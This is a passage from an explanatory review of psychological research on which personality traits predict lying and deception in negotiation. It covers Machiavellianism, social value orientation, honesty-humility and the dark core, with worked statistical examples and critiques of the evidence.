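One explanation is that people act on their moral views only when something brings those views to mind, as Aquino and his colleagues argue about the moral self-view. Forsyth and Nye designed their experiment partly to test this. Calling the request "a lie" should have reminded students who believe in moral rules that they were about to break one. Among these students, the label reduced the number who agreed by three out of 28, and it reduced the number among relativists by the same amount.

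But the reminder was weak. Students later rated whether telling the young man he had a low IQ would be a lie, from 1 ("lie") to 9 ("not a lie"). Those who had heard the word "lie" averaged 2.2, and those who had heard "feedback" averaged 3.2. Nearly all of them seem to have understood that the experimenter was asking for a lie, so the result is weak evidence about people who have not noticed that a moral rule is at stake.

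*The Effects of Ethical Climate and the Availability of Alternatives* (Aquino, 1998) describes an experiment closer to bargaining. Eighty MBA students took part in a role-play between a car manufacturer and a parts supplier, and those made aware of ethical standards on deception deceived less. This supports the idea that reminders matter, but it does not show that idealism starts to predict honesty once people are thinking about ethics, because a negotiator may follow a standard because her employer expects it, whatever her own philosophy.

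The results don't fit another possible explanation, that idealists lie out of kindness. Forsyth and Nye had expected idealists, who care about consequences, to tell a painful lie if it would help the person who heard it. If kindness were the reason, the gap between high and low idealists should have been widest when the lie was supposed to improve the young man's grades. Instead, the gap nearly disappeared in that case and was wide when the students were offered money.

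| Who would benefit | High idealists who agreed | Low idealists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The young man (better grades) | 22 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| The student ($3) | 22 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

So the difference came from low idealists who would not tell the lie for $3. Kindness to the young man cannot explain why so many high idealists would tell it for that amount.

They may have wanted to help the experimenter instead. Forsyth and Nye asked the students who agreed to explain why, and 30 of their 131 reasons were about helping the research. High idealists who had been offered money gave 13 of those 30. If so, an idealistic negotiator may be honest when acting for herself but lie when a boss or client seems to need it. But these students may simply have preferred to be seen as helpful rather than as people who would insult a stranger for $3.

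Forsyth and Nye also consider hypocrisy, the idea that people who profess the highest standards are the most likely to give in to temptation. Their data don't rule it out, but the cheating studies found no such pattern, and one borderline result is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Another explanation they suggest is that idealists normally avoid situations where they must either let someone down or hurt someone, and so are badly prepared when an experimenter puts them in one. People who dislike such choices might avoid jobs in sales for the same reason, in which case little could be learned about professional negotiators from experiments on students.

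### Judgement without restraint

A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire measures how people judge acts, including their own, and not how well they resist temptation. Ethical ideology evidently affects how people feel about what they have done, even where it does not predict their behavior. In Forsyth and Berger's studies, absolutist students thought worse of themselves after cheating than the other types did, while exceptionists reported feeling happier the more they had cheated. Forsyth also cites a survey of 1,020 employed adults in which proneness to guilt correlated at .33 with idealism and -.21 with relativism.

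Other studies have found similar gaps between moral views and conduct. In 1928 the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported on hundreds of children who had taken 33 tests of cheating, lying and stealing. The children's moral values and knowledge of ethics were only weakly related to how they behaved.

However, Mudrack and Mason (2020), in *A relativistic approach to moral judgment in individuals*, note that researchers using Forsyth's questionnaire have usually found high idealists to be more ethical than other people. Pooled correlations between idealism and unethical choices are consistent with this. But Forsyth observes that much of this evidence is based on what people say they have done or would do. He describes one study in which people who planned to fake their answers on future psychological tests scored lower in idealism, a result that itself depended on participants reporting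 those plans honestly.

Self-reports are likely to exaggerate the link between ethical views and conduct, as they may for moral identity. The laboratory studies avoid this problem, but they are small, and most of them put students under heavy pressure. On balance, the later evidence suggests that the scales measure how people judge conduct more than how far they restrain their own, though it does not show that beliefs have no effect on conduct.

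Beliefs about particular tactics predict conduct better than broad ethical views do. In Volkema and colleagues' lease negotiation, approval of questionable tactics predicted how often people used them and whether they used one in their first e-mail (r = .35). A belief about whether misrepresenting the facts is acceptable concerns the behaviour much more directly than a belief about whether morality varies between societies. Counting tactics over a whole negotiation may also measure conduct more dependably than recording a single decision to cheat or not. Directness doesn't fully explain the result, though, since approval of the specific tactics that the researchers counted predicted use less well than approval of questionable tactics in general.

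The other side's behaviour mattered too. Volkema and colleagues' equation predicts that a negotiator whose approval of the tactics was one standard deviation below average would use about one tactic if the other side used none, and about two if the other side used five. For someone one standard deviation above average, the number would rise from about three to nearly five. The researchers conclude that approval and provocation have an especially strong effect together. But their final equation has no separate term for the other side's behaviour, so it cannot distinguish this combined effect from ordinary retaliation, in which people respond to tactics in kind whether or not they approve of them.

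## Competitive and cooperative orientation

Negotiators also differ in how much they care about the other side's payoff relative to their own, which psychologists call social value orientation. Cooperative people want both sides to do well, individualistic people want as much as possible for themselves, and competitive people want to get more than the other side. In experiments, people who care little about the other side's payoff usually deceive more. But cooperative people lie too, especially when they expect the other side to take advantage of them.

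### Orientation as an angle

To measure the orientation, a researcher asks people to divide points or money between themselves and a stranger several times. The researcher averages what each person kept and what the stranger got, and turns the ratio into an angle:

angle = arctan(mean amount given to the other ÷ mean amount kept for oneself)

Arctan, the inverse tangent, converts a slope into an angle. Here it gives the direction from the zero point to a person's average choice on a graph with her own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Someone who on average leaves the other with nothing scores 0 degrees, and someone who shares equally scores 45.

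A woman who keeps 10 points on average and gives the other person 5 has a ratio of 0.5 and an angle of about 27 degrees, which counts as cooperative. A man who keeps 8 points and makes the other person lose 4 has a ratio of −0.5 and an angle of about −27 degrees, which counts as competitive. Multiplying all these payoffs by ten would not change either angle, so the angle doesn't show how much a person wants in total.

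*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) turned this idea into a short test, the Slider Measure. Respondents choose a point on each of six lines, and each point stands for a different division between themselves and another person. The payoffs run from 15 to 100, so the scorer subtracts 50 from the average payoff to each person. A woman who averages 60 for herself and 55 for the other is left with 10 and 5, which gives a score of 27 degrees. Scores between 22.45 and 57.15 count as cooperative, those between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. A perfectly consistent competitor scores −16.26, so the man's −27 could not occur on this test.

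When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at .915. The scores were much more stable than those for idealism and relativism, though a week is a short time. About 59% of the people Murphy and his co-authors tested were cooperative, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. In a separate group of 100, the test's angle score correlated at .24 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. Some collections of recorded negotiations include each bargainer's orientation.

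### Wanting much and wanting more than the other

The man who averaged 8 points for himself and −4 for the other person may not have wanted to beat anyone. If his only alternative was 7 for himself and nothing for the other, he chose the option that gave him more points. But if he could have had 10 for himself and nothing for the other, he made a competitive choice by giving up 2 points to make the other lose 4.

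An older test, the Triple Dominance Measure, offers this kind of choice directly. In one item, respondents choose between 500 points each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person, or 500 for themselves and 100 for the other person. An individualist takes the 560, while a competitor gives up 60 points to finish 400 ahead instead of 260.

The share of people classified as competitive depends heavily on the test. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, compared two tests using data from 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure classified 13.7% as competitive and the Slider Measure only 2.7%, partly because many Slider items have no competitive option.

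Competitors are rare, so researchers often group them with individualists as "proselfs". Experiments on proselfs can show that people who care little about others lie more, but not whether they lie to increase their own gains or to get more than the other side.

Self-interest seems to be enough to motivate deception, even in negotiators who don't care whether the other side does well or badly. O'Connor and Carnevale found that negotiators with individualistic motives were more likely to pretend to oppose something both sides wanted. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, they did this mostly by omission. For example, a job applicant who wants to start in June might hear the employer ask for June, say nothing about wanting it too, and then "give in" in return for a higher salary.

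Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2016), in *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, found that participants in an experimental market for information gave poor information even when this did not raise their own earnings. Those who used deceptive strategies tended to be envious or not prosocial, judging by their behaviour in another game. A wish for the other person to have less, rather than a wish for money, can explain deception that earns the deceiver nothing.

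The game about rainforest tours cannot distinguish senders who only wanted profit from those who wanted to win, because a lie that the rival believed helped both.

### Competitive people, competitive views and instructions to compete

Even a cooperative person can see a particular dispute as a fight. In the tour game, this view predicted both whether senders lied and how big their lies were. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of competitiveness raised the odds of lying by about 23%. (The article reports a 12.3% increase in likelihood, which doesn't match its odds ratio of 1.23.) By this estimate, about 47% of senders whose view of the dispute was one standard deviation less competitive than average would lie, compared with about 67% of those whose view was one standard deviation more competitive.

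The likely reason is that competitive senders had more to hide. The most competitive senders ran 6.41 tours on average, compared with 3.61 for the most cooperative, and senders chose this number before deciding what to tell the rival. Still, competitive senders claimed slightly more tours than cooperative ones (r = .19). Among senders who ran the same number of tours, a competitive view was almost unrelated to the size of the lie (about −.06, calculated from the published correlations). Competitiveness seems to have led people to choose an aggressive plan, which they then had a reason to conceal. In Tasa and Bell's work, extreme opening bids may have led to deception in a similar way.

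Some experimenters instead tell people to compete. Olekalns, Kulik and Chew, in *Sweet Little Lies*, had 120 students negotiate a job contract in pairs. They told some pairs that effective negotiators resist persuasion, appear firm and apply pressure, and that each person's goal was to get the best outcome for themselves. They told the other pairs to show empathy and strengthen the relationship.

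The effect of the instruction to compete depended on the sex of the negotiators and how they saw each other. It made little difference in all-male pairs. In mixed-sex pairs, deception rose when negotiators had little trust in an accommodating partner. In all-female pairs, it rose when partners competed and doubted each other's goodwill, and also when they were accommodating and strongly felt a shared identity. Because both members of a pair got the same instruction, the experiment cannot show whether negotiators were following their own instruction or reacting to their partner's behaviour.

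An instruction also doesn't replace a person's own aims. When the researchers asked the students about their goals, those told to accommodate most often said they wanted both a good relationship and the best possible deal. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about what habitually competitive people do when nobody has told them to compete.

### Whom they deceive

In *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making*, Steinel and De Dreu (2004) ran four experiments with a game in which another person made a decision that affected both players' payoffs. Participants could give this decision maker true information about the payoffs, give false information or withhold information. They gave less true and more false information to a competitive decision maker than to a cooperative one. This difference was larger among cooperative participants than among selfish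 ones.

A competitive decision maker is also easy to mislead in one respect, because they want to do better than the participant and will avoid an option that seems to favour the participant. The participant can misreport the payoffs to steer the decision maker towards an option that harms the decision maker and helps the participant.

Cooperative people behave differently when others share their aims. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) ran three experiments in which people decided whether to reveal, withhold or falsify information that could be pooled. Cooperative participants consistently revealed their important private information honestly, while selfish ones concealed it or lied about it.

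Other people deceive precisely those who seem trustworthy, which researchers call opportunistic betrayal. In another simulated negotiation, one issue was worth nothing to one side, which could pretend to care about it and trade it for something valuable. Negotiators deceived more when they saw the other side as benevolent, trustworthy and principled. The researchers compared pairs of cooperative negotiators, pairs of individualistic negotiators and mixed pairs, and found opportunistic betrayal only in the mixed pairs.

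Olekalns, Horan and Smith (2013), in *Maybe It's Right, Maybe It's Wrong*, explain that trust might invite deception because a trusting person seems less likely to check what he hears, and perhaps less likely to punish a lie. They contrast this opportunism, in which a negotiator lies to people he trusts, with moral pragmatism, in which he lies to people he distrusts because he believes he owes the truth only to those who bargain in good faith.

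They found signs of both among 94 students negotiating a job contract. Students told to seize every chance of gain behaved more like pragmatists, and students told to avoid losses behaved more like opportunists, the reverse of what one might expect. The sample was small and split among four conditions, so the reversal may not hold up, but it is a reason not to assume that ambitious people lie to the trusting and anxious people lie to the untrustworthy.

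### Expecting others to deceive

A negotiator may also lie because she thinks everyone does. In *From belief to deceit*, Mason, Wiley and Ames asked people to rank three views of negotiation by how well they matched their own. One treats negotiation as a game in which tricks are natural, another as a matter of weighing costs and benefits, and the last as an activity that calls for the same integrity as the rest of professional life. They then guessed how many of their peers would rank each view first.

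Respondents greatly overestimated how many people would choose the game. American adults guessed 28%, but 7% did. Managers of non-profit organisations guessed 31%, but 4% did. Chinese students and Turkish executives made similar overestimates. People also assumed that others were like themselves. The few American adults who put the game first guessed that 47% of others would too. More people may hold this view than said so, since some would rather not admit to it.

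Mason and colleagues then followed 98 MBA students through five classroom negotiations. Students who expected more classmates to see negotiation as a game later admitted to being more misleading or dishonest. The researchers conclude that these expectations predicted dishonesty more reliably than the students' own views did.

Their equation suggests the narrower conclusion that expecting deceit went with more admitted dishonesty mainly among students who already accepted deceit. Among students who ranked the game view first, those who expected ten percentage points more of their classmates to share it admitted roughly 0.4 points more dishonesty on a seven-point scale. The difference was almost zero among students who ranked it last. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

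To test whether expectations cause deception, Mason and colleagues told some people that 65% of Americans had ranked the game view last, and others that 65% had ranked it first or second. Everyone then played the seller of a Honda Civic that would soon need transmission work, and the buyer asked about the car's condition. The researchers counted sellers as deceptive if they lied or did not mention the transmission.

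| Test | Sellers | Deceptive when told most people reject tricks | Deceptive when told most people accept tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an e-mail | 190 | 61.6% | 75.8% |
| Live chat with a chance of a bonus | 101 | 45.7% | 85.5% |

The effect in the live chat is large, and uneven dropout does not explain it. Nine sellers left mid-conversation in the group told that most people reject tricks, compared with four in the other group. Even if all nine would have deceived the buyer and all four would have been honest, the deception rates would be about 55% in the first group and 80% in the second.

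The effect of the information itself is less clear. Before bargaining, half of the sellers in the chat also wrote a few sentences on why a reasonable person might lie in a negotiation, and the other half wrote on why one might be honest. This writing may itself have affected how much they lied. The experiment also had no group without such information, so it cannot show how much one message encouraged deception and how much the other discouraged it.

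The sellers do not seem to have lied mainly because they feared this particular buyer. In the e-mail test, the information did not significantly change how likely they thought he was to be lying. In the chat, it changed their estimates by about 20 points out of 100, but these suspicions did not predict who deceived him once the researchers controlled for the information. Mason and colleagues conclude that people lie more when lying seems normal. However, the sellers in the chat rated the buyer only after bargaining, so the ratings may not reflect what they thought when they answered his question.

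Mason and colleagues changed beliefs about people in general, while the negotiators in the mixed pairs were judging one particular partner. This difference helps to reconcile the findings with opportunistic betrayal. A seller who thinks that most people bend the truth, but that this buyer is unusually trusting, has both a justification for lying and an easy target.

### To win or for protection

Competitive people could lie because they want to win or because they expect others to lie to them. These reasons are hard to separate because competitive people also expect worse of others, which resembles the cynicism in Machiavellianism. Liu and colleagues found that competitive people thought fewer people would return a lost wallet than cooperative or individualistic people did. In 1970 the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski proposed the triangle hypothesis, that competitive people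 assume most others are competitive too, while cooperative people expect to meet both cooperative and competitive people.

Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Lewicki and Spencer found that negotiators' approval of ethically marginal tactics depended on how competitive they expected the other side to be, not on their own orientation. This favours self-protection as the explanation, but the study measured approval of tactics rather than actual lying.

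A better way to separate the motives is to remove the threat and see who still lies. *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining* (Koning, 2011) describes such an experiment with Dutch psychology students. An opponent would choose one of three divisions of points: 500 for the student and 200 for the opponent, 200 for the student and 500 for the opponent, or 400 each. Only the student knew these figures. The student had to send them to the opponent, but could first change the number of points listed for the opponent in each division.

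Before sending the figures, students saw three choices the opponent had supposedly made on the Triple Dominance Measure, along with a reason for them. These suggested that the opponent was either cooperative, and would presumably choose 400 each, or proself, and would presumably take the 500. The table shows how the 95 students Koning could classify responded. Promoting a division means making it look the most attractive to the opponent.

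| Student | Opponent | Sent true figures | Promoted 500 for self | Promoted equal split | Other false figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Cooperative | Proself | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Proself | Cooperative | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Proself | Proself | 0 | 13 | 2 | 3 |

Cooperative students lied to 84% of proself opponents but only 44% of cooperative ones. Proself students lied almost every time, including to 12 of the 13 cooperative opponents, so the two groups clearly differed only when the opponent was cooperative. Both groups rated cooperative opponents as caring little about coming out ahead, so the proself students had not simply disbelieved what they read about the opponent. Self-protection therefore explains much of the lying by cooperative people but little of the lying by proselfs, who lied even when they had little to fear.

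But the evidence about proselfs comes from only 13 students, and just 6 of them clearly tried to get the 500 points. The group also included both individualists and competitors, so these students may have wanted points more than victory. Koning told students what the opponent wanted, but not whether the opponent was honest, and the opponent had no chance to lie. The experiment therefore tests fear of greed rather than fear of deceit. Mason and colleagues changed what people believed about others' honesty but did not measure social value orientation. An experiment that did both would show whether competitive people lie less once they believe that others are honest.

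### Lying in self-defence

Suppose a cooperative student faces a proself opponent in Koning's game. If she sends the true figures, he will probably take 500 points and leave her 200. If she lies to make the equal split look better, and he believes her, they get 400 each. Through her deception she gains 200 points and he loses 100, but the result is the fairest available.

A cooperative student who lies to a proself opponent is only partly defending herself. She protects herself from his greed by misleading him about his own interests, but he has not deceived her, and the rules allow him to choose whichever division he likes. Of the 27 cooperative students who lied to a proself opponent, 15 promoted the equal split, but 8 went beyond self-protection and tried to get the 500 points for themselves. Koning had expected some to feel justified in competing with a competitive opponent.

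Negotiators can often protect themselves without lying. Koning's students had to send some figures, whereas participants in Steinel and De Dreu's game could withhold them. In that game, both fear of exploitation and greed led people to withhold true information, but it was greed that led them to give false information. Suppose a woman selling her car fears that a ruthless buyer would push her down to her reservation price of $5,000. She can refuse to reveal that price without inventing a limit of $5,800, although the invented limit may get her a better price. Denying that the car has trouble starting protects her even less, because the buyer's greed has nothing to do with the car's condition.

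A seller who lies in self-defence may also be wrong about the buyer. If people overestimate the number of others who approve of tricks by as much as Mason and colleagues found, some of these lies will hurt honest buyers. In Koning's experiment, students had good evidence that their opponent was cooperative, yet 9 of the 32 cooperative students still falsified the figures to promote an equal split that the opponent would probably have chosen anyway.

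## How far the traits overlap and how much lying they predict

High Machs, people with a weak moral identity, people who easily excuse their own wrongdoing and people who care little about the other side's payoff may largely be the same people. Psychologists gave these tendencies different names partly because they started from different theories, and few measured more than two or three at once. If the traits overlap, their separate correlations with lying can't simply be added together. Together, the traits probably account for between 5% and 10% of the differences in who lies.

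### What the questionnaires share

The first three rows of this table come from the first two coin-flip studies by Jones and Paulhus, and the last two rows come from Moore and colleagues' work on moral disengagement.

| Traits compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | .54 and .58 |
| Psychopathy and narcissism | .41 and .45 |
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | .27 and .37 |
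| Machiavellianism and moral disengagement | .44 |
| Moral disengagement and moral identity | −.55 |

Short questionnaires measure traits imprecisely, which makes the traits look less correlated than they are. A standard correction raises the correlation between Machiavellianism and psychopathy to about .7, so the two share about half their variance. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a 2017 meta-analysis, also found the three dark triad traits substantially correlated and questioned whether they are distinct enough to deserve separate names.

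In Jones and Paulhus's first study, each of the three dark traits correlated with cheating at about .2. The traits overlapped so much in what they predicted that none was a significant predictor when the researchers put all three in one equation.

Ethical ideology fits this pattern less well. Idealism and relativism are almost unrelated, so they cannot both strongly reflect a single underlying trait.

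### Honesty-humility and the dark core

Two groups of psychologists have proposed a broader trait behind the narrower ones. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee added honesty-humility to the usual list of basic personality factors, creating the six-factor HEXACO model. The four parts of honesty-humility are sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Someone who scores low flatters people to get favours, would cheat if it were safe, feels entitled to special treatment and wants expensive things.

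People who score high on one unpleasant trait tend to score high on the rest, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler inferred a common disposition, called the dark core or D. PsyPost's *People with dark personality traits see the world as fundamentally meaningless* describes it as a general tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding or accepting harm to others. People high in D also tend to justify what they do, so the dark core includes something close to moral disengagement.

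Honesty-humility and D correlate at about −.80 once researchers correct for measurement error, so they share about 64% of their variance.

Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of dark traits*, tested whether the narrower traits predict anything beyond their common core. Across ten studies with 10,474 people and eight economic games, the dark traits predicted antisocial play almost entirely through that core.

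In Jones and Paulhus's second study, however, a warning about checks for lying seemed to restrain Machiavellian people but not psychopathic ones. A core common to both traits cannot explain this difference. The evidence for the difference is moderate, but it suggests that the core may be enough to predict who lies when lying is safe, and that the separate traits matter more when lying is risky.

### Five thousand private die rolls

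*Who lies? A large-scale reanalysis* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) provides the best estimate of how well any personality trait predicts dishonesty. It pooled the raw data from 16 studies with 5,002 responses. In most of the studies, participants rolled a die or tossed a coin and earned money, usually €5, if they reported a winning result. Nobody else saw the result, so a participant who lost could safely claim to have won.

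The researchers could not tell who had lied, because some people who reported a win really had won. But they knew the odds of winning, which let them work out the share of people willing to lie:

share reporting a win = d + (1 − d) × p

Here p is the chance of an honest win and d is the share of people who would report a win whatever happened. In one study the chance of winning was 25%, and 50.5% of participants said they had won. Solving the equation gives a d of .34, so about a third were willing to lie. In another study with the same odds and €5 prize, 26.3% reported a win, which implies that about 2% were willing to lie.

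Across all the studies, Heck and colleagues estimated that 26% of people were willing to lie, with a plausible range of 19% to 34%. The estimate was 38% for people one standard deviation below average in honesty-humility and 15% for those one standard deviation above. A rough conversion of this difference gives a correlation of about .27.

Honesty-humility questionnaires can be criticized as circular, like the Mach IV. One statement is that the respondent would be willing to steal a million dollars if sure of never getting caught. But modesty, which has no obvious connection with cheating, predicted honesty about as well as fairness did, and each of the four parts improved on the prediction from the other three. These comparisons are rough because each part had only two or three statements. Participants were probably not just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, since the link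 between their scores and their honesty was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the die roll.

No other basic trait improved the prediction much. Agreeableness, from the older Big Five model of personality, predicted honesty on its own but not once the researchers took honesty-humility into account. They had also expected anxious people to hold back from lying even when otherwise inclined to, but they found evidence against this. Perhaps anxiety didn't deter lying because nobody could be caught. Negotiators' lies may be discovered, so this result may not hold in bargaining.

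The odds of lying fell by about 14% with each extra ten years of age, while sex made no difference. Neither age nor sex accounted for the effect of honesty-humility.

### The dark core and five bargaining tactics

Die-roll tasks do not involve a buyer, but Sekhar and Uppal (2024), in *When the dark one negotiates*, studied the dark core in negotiation. They asked about five kinds of tactic: overly competitive bargaining, false promises, misrepresentation of facts, attacks on the other side's professional network, and improper information gathering.

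Dolan (2025) reports in *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* that 283 managers in India filled in questionnaires in two sessions three weeks apart. Managers with higher dark core scores reported using all five kinds of unethical tactic more often. The link was weaker among managers who highly valued their relationships with other people.

In a second study, 221 business students in India imagined being a supervisor negotiating with a subordinate. They read nine scenarios, which varied how much the two would depend on each other in future and how much unethical tactics would raise the supervisor's earnings (30%, 60% or 90%). Students said they were more likely to use the tactics when the gain was larger and when they depended less on the subordinate. For students with high dark core scores, dependence mattered less, especially when the gain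 was large.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that high Machs behave better towards people they expect to meet again. One possible reason is that the dark core also includes psychopathy, and psychopathic people are less deterred by consequences. The method may also explain the conflict, because students who rate nine versions of one story can easily see what the researchers are varying and may answer as they think a sensible person should. The students also faced no counterpart who could question them or catch them lying. The managers reported on their own behaviour. The two studies show that people with dark traits admit to and approve of deceptive tactics more than others do, but neither study observed lying in an actual negotiation.

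### Adding the traits together

The average correlation of .22 that Moore and colleagues quoted for Machiavellianism comes from *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work. In the same analysis, idealists made fewer unethical choices and relativists made more. Unexpectedly, several of the factors it covered were linked more strongly to unethical behaviour than to unethical intentions, which is evidence against the suspicion that traits predict only what people say they would do.

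Some questionnaire studies report a much stronger link between Machiavellianism and cheating than any behavioural experiment has found. One study in the systematic review *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* reported coefficients of .65 for male students and .69 for female students. When Jones and Paulhus observed cheating directly, the correlations with Machiavellianism ran from .05 to .24.

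There appears to be no meta-analysis of personality and lying in negotiations. Researchers have paid more attention to who gets good deals than to who lies. *The negotiator personality*, for example, tests how well 29 individual differences predict the performance of 238 experienced managers in five negotiation tasks.

A simple calculation shows what the overlap does to the combined prediction. Suppose five traits each correlate at .20 with lying. If they were unrelated to one another, each would explain 4% of the variance and together they would explain 20%. If they instead correlate at .50 with one another, the share they explain together is

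5 × .04 ÷ (1 + 4 × .50) = .067

or about 7%. A sixth trait of the same kind would add less than half a percentage point.

Actual results are close to this. In one of Moore and colleagues' studies, moral disengagement and the other traits together explained 11% of the variation in self-reported misconduct. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024) found that the dark triad, sadism and age together explained about 8% of the variation in who lied about solving puzzles.

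### From a correlation to a number of liars

A correlation of .18 sounds negligible, but its practical meaning depends on how many people lie. In Jones and Paulhus's first study, Machiavellianism correlated at .18 with cheating, and 13% of participants cheated. Score each person 1 for cheating and 0 for not cheating. The standard deviation of these scores is

√(.13 × .87) = .336

and multiplying it by the correlation gives the change in the chance of cheating for each standard deviation of the trait:

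.18 × .336 = .06

Someone one standard deviation above average in Machiavellianism has about a 19% chance of cheating, compared with about 7% for someone one standard deviation below average.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of scorers average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected rate of cheating is 13% plus 1.75 times 6 points, or nearly 24%, so this tenth commits about 18% of the cheating (.1 × .236 ÷ .13).

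This estimate assumes that the chance of cheating rises in a straight line with the trait score, which works near the average but fails at the extremes. For someone more than about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, the line predicts a negative chance of cheating. A curve that cannot fall below zero attributes about 20% of the cheating to the top tenth of scorers, so using a straight line makes little difference here.

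If an employer gave the questionnaire to 1,000 people like these and turned away the 100 with the highest scores, about 24 of those 100 would have cheated and 76 would not. The employer would still hire the other 106 cheats.

Rassin and colleagues found much the same with real scores. They gave 751 volunteers twenty number puzzles, told them that the best performers could win €10 in a lottery, and asked how many they had solved. The last seven puzzles had no solution, so the researchers classed the 74 people who claimed more than 13 as liars, though a few may have miscounted.

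The liars scored higher on all four dark traits, with correlations between .10 and .16, but their scores overlapped so much with the truth-tellers' that the researchers could not find a useful cut-off. Psychopathy scores between 27 and 31 out of 35 were six times as common among liars as among truth-tellers. But there were so many more truth-tellers overall that this range contained about six of them and only about four liars, while the other 70 liars scored outside it.

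Among the 74 liars, psychopathy and narcissism also predicted how much people exaggerated (r = .34 and .31), but Machiavellianism did not (.01). This fits the idea that high Machs are calculating, since a modest exaggeration is less likely to arouse suspicion. However, Rassin and colleagues' Machiavellianism scale was unreliable, so the near-zero correlation is hard to interpret.

### Questions, warnings and money

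Correlations also allow a rough comparison between traits and situations. In Minson and colleagues' iPod sale, the difference in honesty between sellers asked a general question and sellers asked "What problems does it have?" is equivalent to a correlation of about .81. The difference between the question that presumed the iPod had no problems and the one that presumed it had some is equivalent to about .32, which is still larger than the correlation for any trait in the behavioural experiments with large samples.

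But situations do not always matter more than traits. The effect of Jones and Paulhus's warning is equivalent to a correlation of only about .11, compared with .21 for Machiavellianism among people who were not warned. The size of a situation's effect also depends on which conditions the experimenter chooses to compare. Almost any specific question about the iPod would appear to have a large effect when compared with a vague one.

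The effect of money is less consistent. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of dishonest people stayed about the same when the stakes rose substantially. In the hiring negotiations, a prize seemed to make the most scrupulous managers less honest, but a larger follow-up did not support this.

One possible explanation is that it matters who loses by the lie. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, some with private die rolls or coin flips and some in which one player could mislead another. Higher stakes increased lying in the two-player games but not in the private tasks. A bigger prize in a two-player game also changes how much each player gets relative to the other, so envy or competitiveness, rather than a weaker objection to lying, may explain part of this effect. Negotiations resemble the two-player games, so money probably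 matters more in them than the die-roll studies suggest.

A buyer will therefore usually learn more about a used car by asking what problems it has than by trying to judge the seller's character.

### Prolific liars

Although questionnaires identify liars poorly, a small number of people may still tell most of the lies. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% told almost half of all lies. The researchers found the same pattern in a student sample and in data from earlier research.

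Chance alone would produce some concentration, but far less. If everyone had the same tendency to lie and told 1.5 lies a day on average, about 22% of people would tell none on a given day, and the 5% who told the most would account for about 15% of the lies.

A survey of one day cannot show whether the same people lie every day. Someone planning a surprise party might tell a dozen lies that day and none for the rest of the month. Later research led by Levine suggests that some people do lie often over long periods. HealthDay's *Liar Liar Chronic Fibbers Are Rare Study Reveals* (2021) quotes Levine as saying that the top 1% tell more than 15 lies a day, "day in, day out".

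This concentration is compatible with the weak correlations. Serota and colleagues picked out their 5% by counting the lies people had already told, whereas anyone using a questionnaire has to pick people out beforehand. With the figures from the worked example, the 5% with the highest Machiavellianism scores would commit only about 10% of the cheating.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that prolific liars may be the people who score high on the dark triad. In Kashy and DePaulo's diary study, Machiavellianism correlated only weakly with the rate of lying, which gives this idea little support. But an overall correlation can miss a small group with unusual personalities, so a proper test would give dark triad questionnaires to people already known to lie a lot.

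It is also unclear whether people who lie often in daily life also lie often in negotiations. The surveys count every kind of lie, including compliments about a bad haircut, and they rely on people to report accurately how often they lie. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same negotiators through many deals, but most negotiation experiments record only one or two.

### How far to trust the figures

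Most negotiation experiments use students, often on business courses, who have rarely bargained over anything important. The participants in the studies that Heck and colleagues pooled were more representative, with an average age of 41 and about as many men as women. Students in those studies lied no more than other people of the same age, and honesty-humility predicted lying in a varied population, so the use of student samples is probably not the most serious problem.

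A bigger weakness is that each participant usually gets only one chance to lie, which makes traits look less important than they are. The psychologists Hartshorne and May, for example, tested children in the 1920s and concluded that honesty was not a general trait, because a child who cheated on one test often did not cheat on another. Jones and Paulhus note that Hartshorne and May's data, properly interpreted, do show some consistency across different kinds of dishonesty. A trait that correlates at .2 with one lie could correlate more strongly with the number of lies a person tells in a year.

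Publication bias works in the opposite direction. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of it in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour. With 100 participants, about the size of many of the negotiation experiments, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, small published studies will tend to report correlations at least that large, even if the true correlation is smaller. Heck and colleagues reduced the problem by including unpublished data, but 13 of the 16 studies they reanalysed came from teams that included at least one of them, and some of them have built much of their work on honesty-humility. Replications by researchers with no stake in the theory would be more convincing.

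Data Colada, a blog on which three behavioural scientists examine published research, argues that even experiments as simple as a private coin flip differ too much for a pooled average to mean anything. The die-roll studies in which 2% and 34% of people were willing to lie, for the same odds and the same €5, support this. The objection applies more to the overall rate of lying than to the effect of a trait, because researchers can compare high and low scorers within each study before combining the results.

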